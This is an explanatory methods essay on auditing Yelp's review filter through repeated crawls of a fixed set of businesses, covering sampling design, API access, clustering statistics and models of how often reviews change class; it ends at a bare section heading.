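# Auditing a Platform's Review Filter from Outside by Crawling the Same Pages Repeatedly

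## What a review filter does and what an outsider can see

A review filter is an automated classifier that a review site uses to decide which reviews to feature, which to hide, and which to leave out of a business's rating. Yelp, Google and Tripadvisor all run one because a good rating is worth money, which gives owners a reason to praise their own businesses and competitors a reason to complain about them. The sites disclose little about how their filters work, but an outsider can still learn a good deal by collecting every review of a fixed set of businesses at intervals and recording which reviews changed class between collections. Each complete automated pass over the businesses is called a crawl.

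*Reviews in Motion*, published in 2022 by Amos, Maio and two colleagues, is the largest audit of this kind. It covers more than two million reviews from Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses. The four researchers worked at Princeton University, Columbia University and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

### Yelp's three classes

A Yelp reviewer rates a business from one to five stars and writes a text. Yelp's software then places the review in one of two main classes. Recommended reviews appear on the business's page, while Not Recommended reviews go to a separate page, which readers reach through a link below the Recommended ones. A third class, Removed, holds reviews that Yelp has taken down for breaking its terms of service. Yelp (2026) still states on its metrics page for September 2026 that it calculates a business's average rating from Recommended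 reviews alone.

Yelp lists four considerations behind a Not Recommended label: conflicts of interest, solicitation, reliability and usefulness. A reviewer has a conflict of interest if they own the business, work for it, compete with it or received a discount for writing. A solicited review is one the business asked for, a practice Yelp discourages. Reliability is vaguer, but Yelp (2021) gives the example of reviews by "users we just don't know enough about". On usefulness, Yelp (2026) reports that it adjusted the software in 2025 to catch more reviews with too little detail about the customer's experience.

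A first-time reviewer who writes two honest lines about a haircut could do badly on the last two considerations. So a review marked Not Recommended is not necessarily fake, and much of the difficulty in auditing Yelp comes from the temptation to assume that it is. Outsiders mostly cannot find out whether a review is honest. Amos, Maio and Mittal point out in *Reviews in motion* (2022), a longer version of the same study, that only the review's author may know for certain.

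The label matters a great deal to a small business. NBC Los Angeles reported on two brothers whose plastering firm had 49 five-star reviews. Yelp showed nine and hid the other 40. The firm's average stayed at five stars, but prospective customers saw far fewer reviews, and the brothers said that business had slowed.

When the filter reclassifies reviews whose scores differ from the rest, the business's average rating changes too. Amos and colleagues mention a business that goes from 3.5 to 4.5 stars without receiving any new reviews. Reclassifying a few reviews can be enough. Suppose a café has ten Recommended reviews, five with five stars and five with two stars, for an average of 3.5. If the filter moves four of the two-star reviews to Not Recommended, the remaining six average 4.5.

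### What Yelp discloses about the filter

In the release for its 2025 Trust & Safety Report, Yelp says its software evaluates every review on the site using "hundreds of signals related to quality, reliability, and user activity". Yelp does not list the signals or their weights. It says that the system is entirely automated and applies the same rules to every business, and that no employee, business owner or reviewer can override its decisions for any individual business.

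The release also breaks down the roughly 22 million reviews contributed worldwide in 2025. Yelp's software recommended about 70% of them (compared with 78% in 2024, according to Yelp) and hid 17%, or about 3.7 million, as not recommended. Yelp's human moderators, the User Operations team, removed 11%, or about 2.4 million, and reviewers withdrew the remaining 2%.

According to the footnotes, the 11% includes reviews that disappeared because Yelp closed the author's account. Yelp closed more than 1.3 million accounts in 2025 and attributes most of those closures to a wave of fake airline phone-support accounts. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a moderator read a review and rejected it. The promise of "no override" is also narrow, because staff may be unable to move a review between the two main classes but can still remove it from the site. An auditor who sees a review vanish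 from a business's page has to find out whether it changed class or was removed.

Yelp's company report gives the share of reviews not recommended or removed "as of December 31, 2025". A review posted in January that the filter hid in March and restored in November therefore counts as Recommended, the same as one that was never hidden.

### Hidden reviews that anyone can read

Yelp suits this kind of audit because it hides reviews without deleting them. Many other platforms give no access to the reviews they filter out, which is one reason Amos and colleagues chose Yelp. The other is that an earlier team had already collected both filtered and unfiltered reviews for about 200 Chicago restaurants and hotels in 2012, which gave them data for comparison.

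Yelp first opened its filtered reviews to the public in April 2010, according to Fortune's *Yelp grows up* (2010). Visitors had to get past a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors such as an auditor's crawler. Fortune compared the flagged reviews to a secret recipe, because spammers who could see what the filter caught could work out how to get past it. That objection still applies to any call for more disclosure. Yelp dropped the captcha in November 2013 and changed the label on the link from "filtered" to "not currently recommended", according to Local Visibility System's *Yelp has stopped referring to reviews as “filtered”* (2013).

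Outsiders have also counted the Removed class. In 2015 the owners of an Indiana pizzeria said they would not cater a gay wedding, and thousands of people who read the news went to Yelp to review the pizzeria. Fortune (2015) counted 688 one-star and 188 five-star reviews, 1,044 that Yelp did not recommend, and 3,845 that Yelp had removed. Anyone who looked only at the two main classes would have missed most of what Yelp did to that page.

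It is not certain whether a visitor without an account can still open Yelp's Not Recommended page in 2026. The evidence comes from companies that sell scraped Yelp data. HasData's *Yelp Reviews Scraper API*, a product page with sample data from September 2026, offers Not Recommended reviews as an option, ten to a page. That is a good sign that the page still exists and that software can reach it, but HasData does not say whether its software logs in first. Anyone planning an audit should first try opening the page in a fresh browser without logging in to Yelp.

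SerpApi's *Yelp Reviews API*, a rival vendor's documentation, includes a result from 24 December 2024 for a coffee house in Austin, Texas, with 122 Not Recommended reviews. The first three are one-star reviews dated 30 November 2024 that complain about an overbooked Christmas light show. Two come from accounts with no friends on Yelp and a single review each; the third reviewer had 90 friends and 17 reviews. An outsider who reads all three cannot tell whether the filter caught a pile-on or hid honest complaints about a bad evening.

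### Repeated crawling among other kinds of audit

Researchers have several ways to examine a platform's algorithms. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who studied the software that selects posts on the social network X, take five from an earlier taxonomy:

- In a code audit, the auditor reads the program itself.
- In a scraping audit, the auditor collects the platform's pages and looks for patterns in them.
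- In a sock-puppet audit, simulated accounts pose as users, and the auditor records what the platform shows them.
- In a carrier-puppet audit, the simulated accounts also act on the live platform, for instance by posting, so real users may feel the effects.
- In a crowd-sourced audit, the auditor recruits real users, who share what they see.

Repeated crawling is a scraping audit run on a schedule. It suits a review filter because a review's class feeds into a single public rating, so the auditor does not need a range of simulated or recruited users. An auditor who posted test reviews through simulated accounts would know for certain that those reviews were fake, but would also be putting them in front of people choosing a restaurant.

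Methods that work from outside can show how a system behaves but not why, as Bekavac and Mayer point out. Singhal and Pacheco (2025), in *Auditing Yelp's Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness*, found that Yelp's software disproportionately hides reviews by less established users, but this pattern doesn't show which signals the software uses. Yelp might count a reviewer's friends directly, or use some other signal that new users tend to lack.

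Auditors can rarely read a platform's code to see how its filter works. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 survey of 176 algorithm audits in which only one team had inspected source code directly. Even published code may leave out parts of the system. In the code that X published, they found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

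### Why one crawl is not enough

Yelp acknowledges that a review's class can change. Its report for 2020 says that the software re-evaluates all reviews "generally on a daily basis" and that reviews can move back and forth between the two main sections. Its 2024 report adds that a review may move as the software gets more information about the reviewer and the business. Amos and colleagues note that Yelp does not disclose how often reviews move.

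A single crawl cannot show how many reviews Yelp has reclassified. A business with 1,000 reviews could have 100 hidden today and 100 hidden in six months, whether the filter kept the same 100 hidden or released 50 and hid 50 others. Posting dates do not help, because they record when a customer wrote the review, not when Yelp last changed its class. The dataset that Yelp publishes for academic use does not help either, because it is out of date and omits Not Recommended reviews.

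Several research teams have trained or tested their own detectors on Yelp's two main classes, treating Not Recommended reviews as fake and Recommended ones as genuine. If reviews move between the classes over time, some of those labels would have been different had the team crawled a month later.

An auditor needs at least two crawls to detect a reclassification, meaning a change of class in either direction, and at least three to detect that a review has left its class and later returned to it. Amos and colleagues built datasets with both short and long gaps between crawls. The EYG ("eight year gap") dataset pairs the earlier team's 2012 crawl with Amos and colleagues' 2020 crawl of the same businesses. The CHI dataset covers a much larger set of Chicago-area businesses over eleven months. The UDIS dataset covers the whole United States and has two parts, UDS, which samples areas by population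 density, and UIS, which samples them by household income.

| Dataset | Businesses | Unique reviews | Crawls | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EYG | 201 | 196,383 | 2 | 8 years |
| CHI | 5,773 | 1,395,870 | 8 | 11 months |
| UDS | 2,829 | 358,184 | 4 | 4 months |
| UIS | 2,843 | 292,107 | 4 | 4 months |

The crawler recorded each review again on every visit, so the CHI dataset alone has about 10.5 million observations of 1.4 million reviews, an average of between seven and eight per review. Other researchers can request the data in pseudonymised form from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, which announced the release in *We are releasing three longitudinal datasets of Yelp review recommendations* (2022).

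## Choosing which businesses to follow

An outsider cannot crawl all of Yelp every month, so an auditor picks a list of businesses and crawls the same ones each time. The choice of list strongly affects what the audit can find out. Amos and colleagues used a different kind of list for each of their three datasets.

### Reusing an old study's businesses

Mukherjee and colleagues ran the 2012 crawl behind EYG, starting from about 200 Chicago restaurants and hotels. They also collected everything else those businesses' reviewers had written, and then basic details of the other businesses they found this way. Amos and colleagues revisited only the original restaurants and hotels, because the 2012 data was most complete for those.

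This gave them a baseline that nobody could collect today, since Yelp does not publish the class a review had in 2012. But they had to accept a sample that someone else had chosen for another purpose, so EYG cannot show how the filter treats dentists or plumbers. The eight-year comparison is also limited to reviews that appear in both crawls, which are about 67,000 of the dataset's 196,383 unique reviews. Customers presumably wrote many of the others after 2012.

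A new team could treat the Princeton data the same way by recrawling the CHI businesses in 2026, which would give a gap of about five years and a baseline of 1.4 million reviews. The standard pseudonymised release replaces each review's text with an identifier. The original team used the text to recognise a review from one crawl to the next, so a new team would need the version that includes it. Amos, Maio and Mittal (2022) ask anyone who requests that version to explain why the pseudonymised release is not enough and how they will protect reviewers' privacy.

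### Taking every business in a few ZIP codes

For CHI, the researchers selected all the businesses in the ZIP codes (US postal areas) where the EYG businesses were. The overlap let them keep following some of the EYG restaurants and hotels, but at much shorter intervals.

The main benefit of covering an area completely is that it catches several reviews by the same person. CHI has 2.7 to 3.4 unique reviews per author, and UDS, the density half of the national sample, has 1.4 to 1.7. These are ranges because the researchers often could not tell whether the author of a hidden review had also written a Recommended one. An auditor who sees only one review per author cannot tell whether Yelp reclassified that review alone or everything the author had written. In CHI the reclassifications mostly followed the author, which would have been hard to see in a thinner sample.

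CHI covers only the Chicago metropolitan area, so its eight crawls will not show whether Yelp's filter behaves differently elsewhere, such as in rural Montana, however many reviews they collect.

### Sampling the whole country

Amos and colleagues built UDIS to get a more representative range of places. They used stratified sampling, which means dividing the population into groups, called strata, and sampling each group separately. A plain random draw could easily have left them with too few businesses from some kinds of area to say anything about those areas. The procedure for the density half went as follows:

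1. They took population and density figures from the US Census for ZIP Code Tabulation Areas, which are census areas that approximate postal ZIP codes. They needed these stand-ins because the Census Bureau's figures describe its own areas, while a Yelp address carries a postal ZIP code. The two usually match, but not always.
2. They sorted the areas by population density and cut them into five strata, each with about a fifth of the population.
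3. Within each stratum they drew ZIP codes at random, all with the same chance, and counted the businesses in each through Yelp's search interface. They stopped once the stratum had at least 500 businesses.
4. They froze the list and crawled it four times, once a month.

They then did the same with median household income in place of density, which produced UIS.

| Stratum | Density (people per km²) | Median household income |
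|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0–67 | $0–$55,000 |
| Second fifth | 67–302 | $55,000–$68,000 |
| Middle fifth | 302–881 | $68,000–$82,000 |
| Fourth fifth | 881–1,873 | $82,000–$105,000 |
| Highest fifth | 1,873–57,541 | $105,000–$250,000 |

The two columns divide the country separately, so a ZIP code in the lowest density stratum can be in any income stratum.

Some strata are broad. The densest area in the top density stratum has about 30 times as many people per square kilometre as the least dense, so ordinary suburbs are grouped with the most crowded city blocks in the country. Density also measures where people live, which may not be where they eat, so a business district with hundreds of restaurants and few residents can land in a low-density stratum. Amos and colleagues similarly acknowledge that reviewers may travel in from elsewhere and that a single ZIP code may contain very different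 neighbourhoods. Any difference between strata is therefore a difference between kinds of place, and is weak evidence about reviewers' incomes.

### Building the list through Yelp's search interface

The researchers used the Yelp Fusion API, which lets software search Yelp's listings directly, to find the businesses in each ZIP code. The search results were their sampling frame, the list from which a sample is drawn, so the audit could not include a business that the search never returned.

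Yelp's search returns a limited number of businesses per query. Yelp's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from when the interface was still free, put the limit at 1,000, in batches of 50. The limit seems to be much lower now. *Search* (hugo697, 2025), a developer's script for calling the interface, gives it as 240.

When a search hit the limit, Amos and colleagues split it into narrower searches, merged the results, and dropped any business whose address was outside the target ZIP codes. Suppose a ZIP code has 600 businesses. A search for all of them returns 240, which is the limit, so the auditor splits it by category. A search for dentists returns 35, so that category is complete. A search for restaurants returns 240 again, so the auditor has to split it further, perhaps by cuisine. The splitting stops when every search returns fewer results than the limit. Some businesses will appear under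 two categories, and the auditor removes the duplicates by Yelp's business ID.

The way the auditor splits the searches affects which businesses are found. If the auditor splits by price, a business with no price level will probably appear in none of the four searches. Splitting by opening hours is worse, because the results depend on when the auditor searches. If the auditor stops splitting while a search still hits the result limit, that search returns only the highest-ranked businesses, which biases the list towards prominent ones.

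Splitting searches by location avoids the problem of missing categories. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, used this method to list every restaurant, café and bar in two areas of Bali through Google's equivalent interface, which returns at most 20 places per search. The software searched a grid of cells and, whenever a cell returned 20 places, divided it into four and searched again, down to a radius of 130 metres. The grid took 760 requests. Pitenin then looked up about 220 names that AI assistants had recommended but that matched nothing on the list. These lookups added 70 venues, including hotel restaurants and coworking cafés that Google files under other headings, and brought the total to 4,776. Yelp's search also accepts a latitude, longitude and radius, so the same method should work there if the circles overlap enough to leave no gaps.

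Pitenin also checked the list against one from Foursquare, a separate directory of places. A Yelp auditor could similarly check theirs against a city's register of restaurant licences. If the auditor looks up 100 restaurants from the register on Yelp by hand, finds pages for 80, and already has 76 of those on the list, the list covers roughly 95% of the restaurants on Yelp. That estimate is too high if the list and the register tend to miss the same obscure places.

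Even a careful search will miss some businesses. Amos and colleagues required an address in a target ZIP code, which excluded any plumber or wedding photographer who lists no street address. According to hugo697, the interface also leaves out businesses without any reviews. This does no harm if they truly have none, because there is nothing to reclassify. But it is unclear whether the interface also leaves out businesses whose reviews are all Not Recommended, which are the ones the filter has affected most. An auditor can test this before starting by finding a few such businesses on the website and checking whether the interface returns them.

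### What the interface costs in 2026

Yelp used to allow 500 free API requests a day for non-commercial use. It ended this in the summer of 2024, in some cases with four days' notice, according to *Yelp API*, a review by the software vendor Supergood. Yelp apologised for the "abbreviated transition" and gave the affected developers more time, according to a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Yelp's Lack of Transparency Around API Charges Angers Developers* (2024). The new plans cost $7.99 to $14.99 per 1,000 requests, according to App Developer Magazine's *Yelp Fusion API outrageous new pricing*.

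The interface is now called the Places API, and Yelp sells it in three plans at $229, $299 and $643 a month, after a 30-day trial with 5,000 free calls. The $229 starting price still applied in July 2026, when Supergood last checked. The cheapest plan includes no review text, but an auditor who only needs a list of businesses can do without it. At 50 businesses per call, all 5,773 CHI businesses would fit into 116 calls. Even if splitting the searches took 20 times as many calls, the total would stay within the trial allowance.

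Permission may be a bigger obstacle than price. Yelp licenses the Places API for showing Yelp content in consumer products, and an audit is not a consumer product. The rules for the older interface did not permit analysis, and they let developers store business IDs indefinitely but other content for no more than 24 hours. Under rules like these, an auditor could keep a frozen list of IDs but would have to delete the names and ratings within a day. Anyone planning an audit should read the current terms before buying a plan, or ask Yelp for written permission.

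Yelp sells a separate licence, the Insights API, for internal analysis. Its top plan includes full review text and starts at eight cents per business over 12 months. The price calculator begins at 50,000 businesses, which would come to $4,000, an affordable amount for a funded research team. Yelp's description of the plan does not mention Not Recommended reviews, so a buyer should ask about them before paying. Even the most expensive Places API plan returns only seven short excerpts per business, so an auditor can use it to find businesses but still has to collect the reviews from the website.

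### Why Yelp's open dataset is not enough

Yelp offers a free dataset for educational use, which it says contains 6,990,280 reviews of 150,346 businesses in 11 metropolitan areas. The dataset can't replace a crawl because it has no Not Recommended reviews to compare with the recommended ones.

Comparing an old release of the Yelp dataset with a newer one does not show which reviews the filter hid, because a review would be missing from the newer release whether Yelp had moved it to Not Recommended, Yelp had removed it, or its author had deleted it. The releases also cover different places. According to SJSU's *New Version of the Yelp Dataset!* (2022), the 11 areas in the 2022 release differed from those in the previous two releases.

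### Why a million reviews are not a million observations

Reviews of the same business are not independent, so estimates from UDS can be less precise than its 358,184 unique reviews suggest. If a restaurant buys 30 reviews and the filter hides all of them in the same week, the auditor records 30 reclassifications for a single event.

Statisticians call this clustering and measure its cost with the design effect. This is the variance of an estimate from the clustered sample divided by the variance that the same number of independent reviews would give:

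design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of reviews per business, and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar reviews of the same business are in whether they change class. If ρ is 0, the reviews change class independently of each other and the design effect is 1. If ρ is 1, a business's reviews either all change class or all stay the same, so each business counts as one observation.

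UDS has 358,184 reviews of 2,829 businesses, or about 127 each. Amos and colleagues do not report ρ, so the value used here, 0.02, is an assumption. It means that reviews of the same business are only slightly alike. The design effect is then 1 + 126 × 0.02, or about 3.5, and confidence intervals widen by its square root, almost 1.9 times. The sample carries about as much information as 102,000 independent reviews.

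The result depends heavily on the assumed ρ. The interval widens by a factor of about 1.3 if ρ is 0.005 and 2.7 if ρ is 0.05. The formula also assumes that every business has the same number of reviews, which is not true on Yelp. To correct for this, the auditor replaces m with m(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the number of reviews per business divided by its mean. If c is 1, the design effect for UDS rises from 3.5 to about 6.

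The published rates give some reason to take clustering seriously. Amos and colleagues found that 0.54% of reviews in UDS and 0.61% in UIS, two samples from the same country, changed class over the same four months. If all the reviews were independent, that gap would be about 3.7 standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance. With ρ at 0.02, it would be about 2.1. Clustering could therefore explain a good part of the gap, though the two samples also contain different mixes of places.

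Reviews also cluster by author, across businesses. If each author had three reviews and Yelp always moved them together, the design effect from authors alone would be 3. This clustering matters more in CHI than in UDIS. It makes CHI good for studying authors, but it also means that CHI's 1.4 million reviews provide less information than the same number of independent reviews would.

Once the data is in, an auditor can use a bootstrap, the usual solution, instead of guessing ρ. The auditor draws businesses at random from the list, allowing repeats, until the new list is as long as the original, and then recalculates the reclassification rate. After a thousand repetitions, the spread of the results gives a confidence interval that accounts for clustering by business. For UDIS, the auditor should redraw whole ZIP codes within each stratum, because that is how the researchers drew the original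 sample. For CHI, it makes sense to run the bootstrap once by business and once by author, and report the wider interval.

Adding more businesses improves an audit more than choosing businesses with more reviews. If UDS had the same number of reviews from twice as many businesses, the design effect at the same ρ would fall to about 2.2, and the sample would be as informative as about 159,000 independent reviews.

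### The stopping rule and unequal chances of selection

Drawing ZIP codes until a stratum has 500 businesses is convenient because it guarantees every stratum a reasonable number. The total exceeds the 2,500 businesses that five strata of 500 would give, because whole ZIP codes are added at a time. UDS and UIS each ended up with more than 2,800.

The rule slightly over-represents businesses in large ZIP codes, because a large ZIP code is more likely to take the count past 500. For example, if half the ZIP codes in a stratum have 100 businesses and half have 600, the large ones contain about 86% of all businesses. Samples drawn under this rule would, on average, take 87% of their businesses from those large ZIP codes.

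The more serious problem is that the rule may allow sampling to stop after very few ZIP codes. In the same example, half of all samples would stop after one ZIP code, and the auditor would be describing a fifth of the country's population from one neighbourhood. A rural stratum with five businesses per ZIP code would need about 100 ZIP codes to reach the same 500-business minimum, so its estimate would be far more trustworthy. An auditor can avoid this problem by also requiring a minimum number of ZIP codes, say 30 per stratum, and randomly selecting businesses from the largest ZIP codes.

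Businesses in different strata also have different chances of selection. The strata have about the same number of people but different numbers of businesses. Suppose the auditor draws 80 of the 8,000 ZIP codes in one stratum and four of the 2,000 in another. Each business sampled from the first stratum then represents 100 businesses, and each one from the second represents 500. An estimate within a single stratum doesn't need to account for this difference. For a national rate, the auditor has to weight each business by the number it represents, or the first stratum will count for too much.

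Amos and colleagues describe no such weights, so their overall rates for UDS and UIS are best read as rates for those samples, not for Yelp in the United States. Combining the two samples complicates the weighting further because it gives every ZIP code two chances of selection. If those chances are p and q, the probability of being selected at least once is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). To weight the results later, an auditor needs to record how many ZIP codes each stratum contained and how many were drawn from it.

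### Closures and openings on a frozen list

Amos and colleagues kept each list of businesses the same across all crawls. If they had added new businesses every month, the reclassification rate could have risen or fallen because the mix of businesses had changed.

A frozen list of businesses becomes outdated, which hardly matters over the four months of UDIS but matters a lot over the eight years of EYG. No business that opened after the 2012 crawl is on EYG's list, so by 2020 every business on it had been on Yelp for at least eight years. A filter that relies on Yelp's information about a business may well treat new businesses differently.

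Closures cause a different kind of error. If a restaurant closes and its page disappears between two crawls, software that doesn't check for missing pages could record several hundred review removals. The CHI and UDIS crawls took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when closures were a particular concern. At each crawl, the auditor should record whether each business is open, closed, or missing from the site, and should analyse missing pages separately from missing reviews.

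For an audit that runs longer than a year, a reasonable compromise is to keep the original list and add a small new sample, chosen by the same rules, every six months. The original businesses provide an unbroken series, and if the auditor reports the two groups separately, the newer ones show whether that series still resembles the rest of the site.

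## Choosing how often to crawl and estimating the rate of change

A crawl shows a review's class only at the moment the page loads. If a review is Recommended on 1 March and Not Recommended on 1 April, Yelp moved it between those dates, but the auditor cannot tell on which day. If it is Recommended on both dates, Yelp may have left it alone, or may have hidden it on 5 March and restored it on 15 March.

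Uncertainty about the date of a change is a minor problem. An auditor who assumes that every change happened halfway between two crawls will be wrong by at most half the gap, which is about two weeks with monthly crawls. Pairs of changes that cancel out between crawls are a bigger problem, because the auditor doesn't count them and the filter looks more stable than it is.

A crawl of thousands of businesses also takes time. Amos and colleagues visited businesses in no fixed order, so the time between two visits to the same one could differ from the planned interval. An auditor should store the time of every page load and calculate each gap from those times.

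### One gap of eight years

The EYG dataset has only two crawls, so a small table can show all its reclassifications. The table covers the 66,922 reviews that Amos and colleagues could find in both years.

| | Recommended in 2012 | Not Recommended in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended in 2020 | 56,048 | 3,566 |
| Not Recommended in 2020 | 2,249 | 5,059 |

In all, 5,815 reviews (8.69%) changed class, but hidden reviews did so far more often than Recommended ones. Of the reviews that Yelp was hiding in 2012, 41.3% were Recommended by 2020, while only 3.9% of the Recommended reviews had become hidden.

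The overall percentage therefore depends on the share of reviews that started out hidden. In EYG that share was about 13%. If it had been 25%, the same upward and downward rates would have produced an overall figure of about 13% instead of 8.69%. Auditors comparing two samples should always report the two rates separately.

The table doesn't show what happened between 2012 and 2020, so some of the 56,048 reviews in the top left cell may have been on the Not Recommended page for years during that time.

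### Eight crawls in eleven months

The CHI dataset covers eight crawls and records the sequence of classes for each review. In the table below, R means Recommended and N means Not Recommended, and repeated sightings in the same class count once. The counts leave out an anomaly in the third crawl, which the researchers corrected.

| Changes seen | Pattern | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | R | 1,235,194 |
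| 0 | N | 148,278 |
| 1 | R → N | 4,953 |
| 1 | N → R | 5,573 |
| 2 | R → N → R | 706 |
| 2 | N → R → N | 373 |
| 3 | R → N → R → N | 60 |
| 3 | N → R → N → R | 75 |
| 4 | R → N → R → N → R | 14 |
| 4 | N → R → N → R → N | 15 |
| 5 | N → R → N → R → N → R | 2 |

The rows with three or more changes add up to 166 reviews. Amos and colleagues give 157 in their table but 166 in a graph of the same data, so 157 is probably a slip. Altogether, 11,771 reviews changed class at least once, or 0.84% of those in the table. The study's summary figure is 0.87%.

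Four of these patterns begin and end in the same class: R → N → R, N → R → N and the two with four changes. If the researchers had compared only each review's first and last class, they would have missed the changes in the 1,108 reviews that followed these patterns, 9% of all those that changed.

The loss is larger when measured in changes. The eight crawls recorded 13,215 changes, counting each move separately. Comparing only each review's first and last class finds at most one change per review, or 10,663 in total, so it misses about 19%.

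The true loss must be even higher, because CHI's own crawls were almost seven weeks apart on average. If Yelp hid a review for ten days between two of those crawls, that review is in the top row of the table.

### What each schedule costs

Each CHI crawl collected about 1.3 million reviews, which takes at least 131,000 page loads at ten reviews per page. The table below applies this figure to three year-long schedules covering the same businesses. The last column gives the chance that at least one crawl falls within a ten-day period when a review is in the other class.

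| Schedule | Page loads | A change is dated to within | Chance of seeing a ten-day stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 crawls, a year apart | 0.26 million | a year | 3% |
| 13 monthly crawls | 1.7 million | a month | 33% |
| 366 daily crawls | 48 million | a day | 100% |

Two crawls take little work, and a long gap between them gives slow changes time to add up. In CHI, 3.7% of initially hidden reviews were Recommended after eleven months, compared with 41.3% in EYG after eight years. A long gap suits an auditor who wants to know how many of today's labels will still hold in several years, but it is nearly useless for finding temporary changes or linking a change to an event.

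Monthly crawls can link a batch of changes to a known software update if nothing else happened that month, but they miss most status changes that last only a week or two.

Yelp says it re-evaluates reviews daily, so there is little to gain from crawling more often than that. Daily crawling has been practical on a large scale for decades. Fetterly, Manasse and colleagues (2004) describe a study in which Cho and Garcia-Molina crawled 720,000 web pages every day for four months. But those pages were spread over many sites, whereas a Yelp audit sends all its requests to one. At one page per second, a single crawl of the CHI businesses would take 36 hours, which is too long for a daily schedule. A random subset of 300 businesses would need about 6,800 page loads, or under two hours a day.

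### Why dividing by the number of months misleads

Amos and colleagues compared their two datasets by dividing each percentage by the length of the study. EYG's 8.69% over eight years comes to 0.09% a month, and CHI's 0.87% over eleven months comes to 0.08%.

They found the similarity puzzling. They had expected EYG to have the lower rate, because newer reviews change class more often and they took the EYG reviews to be the older ones. They suggest that the filter may be more stable today, or that Yelp may have overhauled it between the two EYG crawls, but they say the cause is unclear.

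Dividing the number of changes by the elapsed time works only if the counted changes add up steadily. In EYG they cannot, because a review counts at most once, however often Yelp moves it, and not at all if it ends up where it started. As the gap between crawls grows, more changes go uncounted and the monthly average falls.

The average also falls if most of the change comes early in a review's life. In *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025), for example, 12% of posts had been deleted 26 days after posting and 20% after 215 days. Dividing by time gives 0.46% a day for the shorter period and 0.09% for the longer one, a fivefold difference.

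### A model with two states and constant rates

A better comparison starts from the underlying rates. Suppose that every hidden review has the same constant chance per year of moving up, u, and every Recommended review the same constant chance of moving down, d. The probability that a hidden review is Recommended after t years is then

P(up) = u/(u + d) × (1 − e^(−(u + d)t))

and the probability that a Recommended review is hidden after t years is

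P(down) = d/(u + d) × (1 − e^(−(u + d)t))

Both formulas allow for reviews that move several times. As the gap t grows, the exponential term approaches zero and the probabilities level off, so after a very long gap the chance that a review is Recommended no longer depends on where it started.

With two crawls, an auditor can solve for the rates by hand. Let A be the share of hidden reviews that ended up Recommended, and B the share of Recommended reviews that ended up hidden. Then

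u + d = −ln(1 − A − B) / t

and u is the fraction A/(A + B) of that sum. If A and B add up to 1 or more, no constant rates fit the data.

Amos and colleagues did not fit this model, so these results are a new calculation from their published counts. For EYG, A is 0.413, B is 0.039 and t is 8. The sum u + d is 0.075, which gives an upward rate of about 6.9% a year and a downward rate of about 0.64%. At those rates, Yelp would have made around 7,400 changes to the EYG reviews over the eight years. The two crawls detected 5,815, so they missed about a fifth.

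The fitted rates also predict that, over eleven months, 6.1% of hidden reviews in CHI would move up and 0.57% of Recommended reviews would move down. The actual figures, based on each review's first and last class, were about 3.7% and 0.40%.

| Data used | Upward rate per year | Downward rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| EYG, 2012 and 2020 | 6.9% | 0.64% |
| CHI, first and last class only | 4.1% | 0.45% |
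| CHI, every observed change | 4.9% | 0.55% |

So the near tie between 0.09% and 0.08% a month comes mostly from the method. With each dataset's starting mix of classes, the first two rows of the table correspond to about 0.12% of reviews a month in EYG and 0.07% in CHI.

In the two CHI rows, the rates are about a fifth higher when every crawl is used. The rows should agree if the rates are constant, since the model allows for changes that cancel out. The difference means there is more back-and-forth movement than the model can explain.

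### Why the lower CHI rates do not prove a steadier filter

The results may mean that Yelp's filter reclassified reviews less often in 2021 than it had over the previous decade, but there are other explanations.

Review age is probably the most important factor. The EYG reviews have earlier posting dates, as Amos and colleagues say, but they were younger when observation began. The earliest Yelp reviews in EYG date from 2004, so none was more than about eight years old at the 2012 crawl. CHI includes reviews from as early as 2005, which were 15 years old when crawling started. Age matters in CHI, where only about a fifth of the reviews that changed class exactly twice dated from before 2018. Rates fitted to EYG, which followed many reviews from their first years onward, would then be too high for CHI's older reviews.

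The filter may also reclassify many reviews at once. Search Engine Land's *What you need to know about Yelp’s latest update dubbed ‘Ghost’* describes a sudden loss of Recommended reviews, apparently in the autumn of 2018. By mid-November, 40% of one Californian chiropractor's reviews had moved to Not Recommended, and some businesses had lost more than 1,000 reviews. Search Engine Roundtable's *Yelp's Ghost Update In October* mentions an auto repair shop that went from 42 reviews to 35 in about a month. When asked about an algorithm change, Yelp said only that recommendations change over time as the software gets new information.

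These reports come from search marketers and their clients, who had noticed a problem, so they don't show how many businesses were affected. But a wave in 2018 would fall inside the EYG gap and raise its average, while the CHI crawls may have missed such an event. Amos and colleagues found no CHI crawl with significantly more reclassifications than the others.

Some reviews were also missing from some crawls, which gave them less time to change. The average CHI review appears in 7.5 of the eight crawls. If all the absences fall at the beginning or end, the average review was observed for a little over ten months, and the predicted upward share drops from 6.1% to about 5.7%, which closes only a small part of the gap.

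Which reviews are missing may matter more. Amos and colleagues compared each pair of adjacent CHI crawls in both directions and found that up to 4.5% of the reviews in one were absent from the other. That figure includes newly posted reviews as well as lost ones, but it is still several times the share that changed class in the whole study. Content that disappears can differ a lot from content that stays. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), only 54% of political posts were still online at the last check, compared with 79% of the others. If Yelp tends to remove the same kinds of review that it reclassifies, the remaining reviews will make its classifications look more stable than they are.

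Differences between individual reviews bias the comparison the other way. At the rates in the last row of the table, constant chances would give about 160 CHI reviews with exactly two changes, even if the crawls missed no pairs of changes. The actual number is 1,079, nearly seven times as many, so a small group of reviews evidently changes much more often than the rest. Eight years without a crawl would hide more of that group's changes than seven weeks would, so EYG's true rates were probably higher than the fitted ones, and the gap between EYG and CHI was probably wider.

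The two datasets also cover different businesses, since EYG has only restaurants and hotels. A fairer test would use the EYG businesses that are also in CHI, restrict the CHI reviews to those posted since 2012, and refit the model. If the rates were still well below EYG's, age and business type would no longer be good explanations, but a wave in 2018 still would be.

### Established methods for periodic visits

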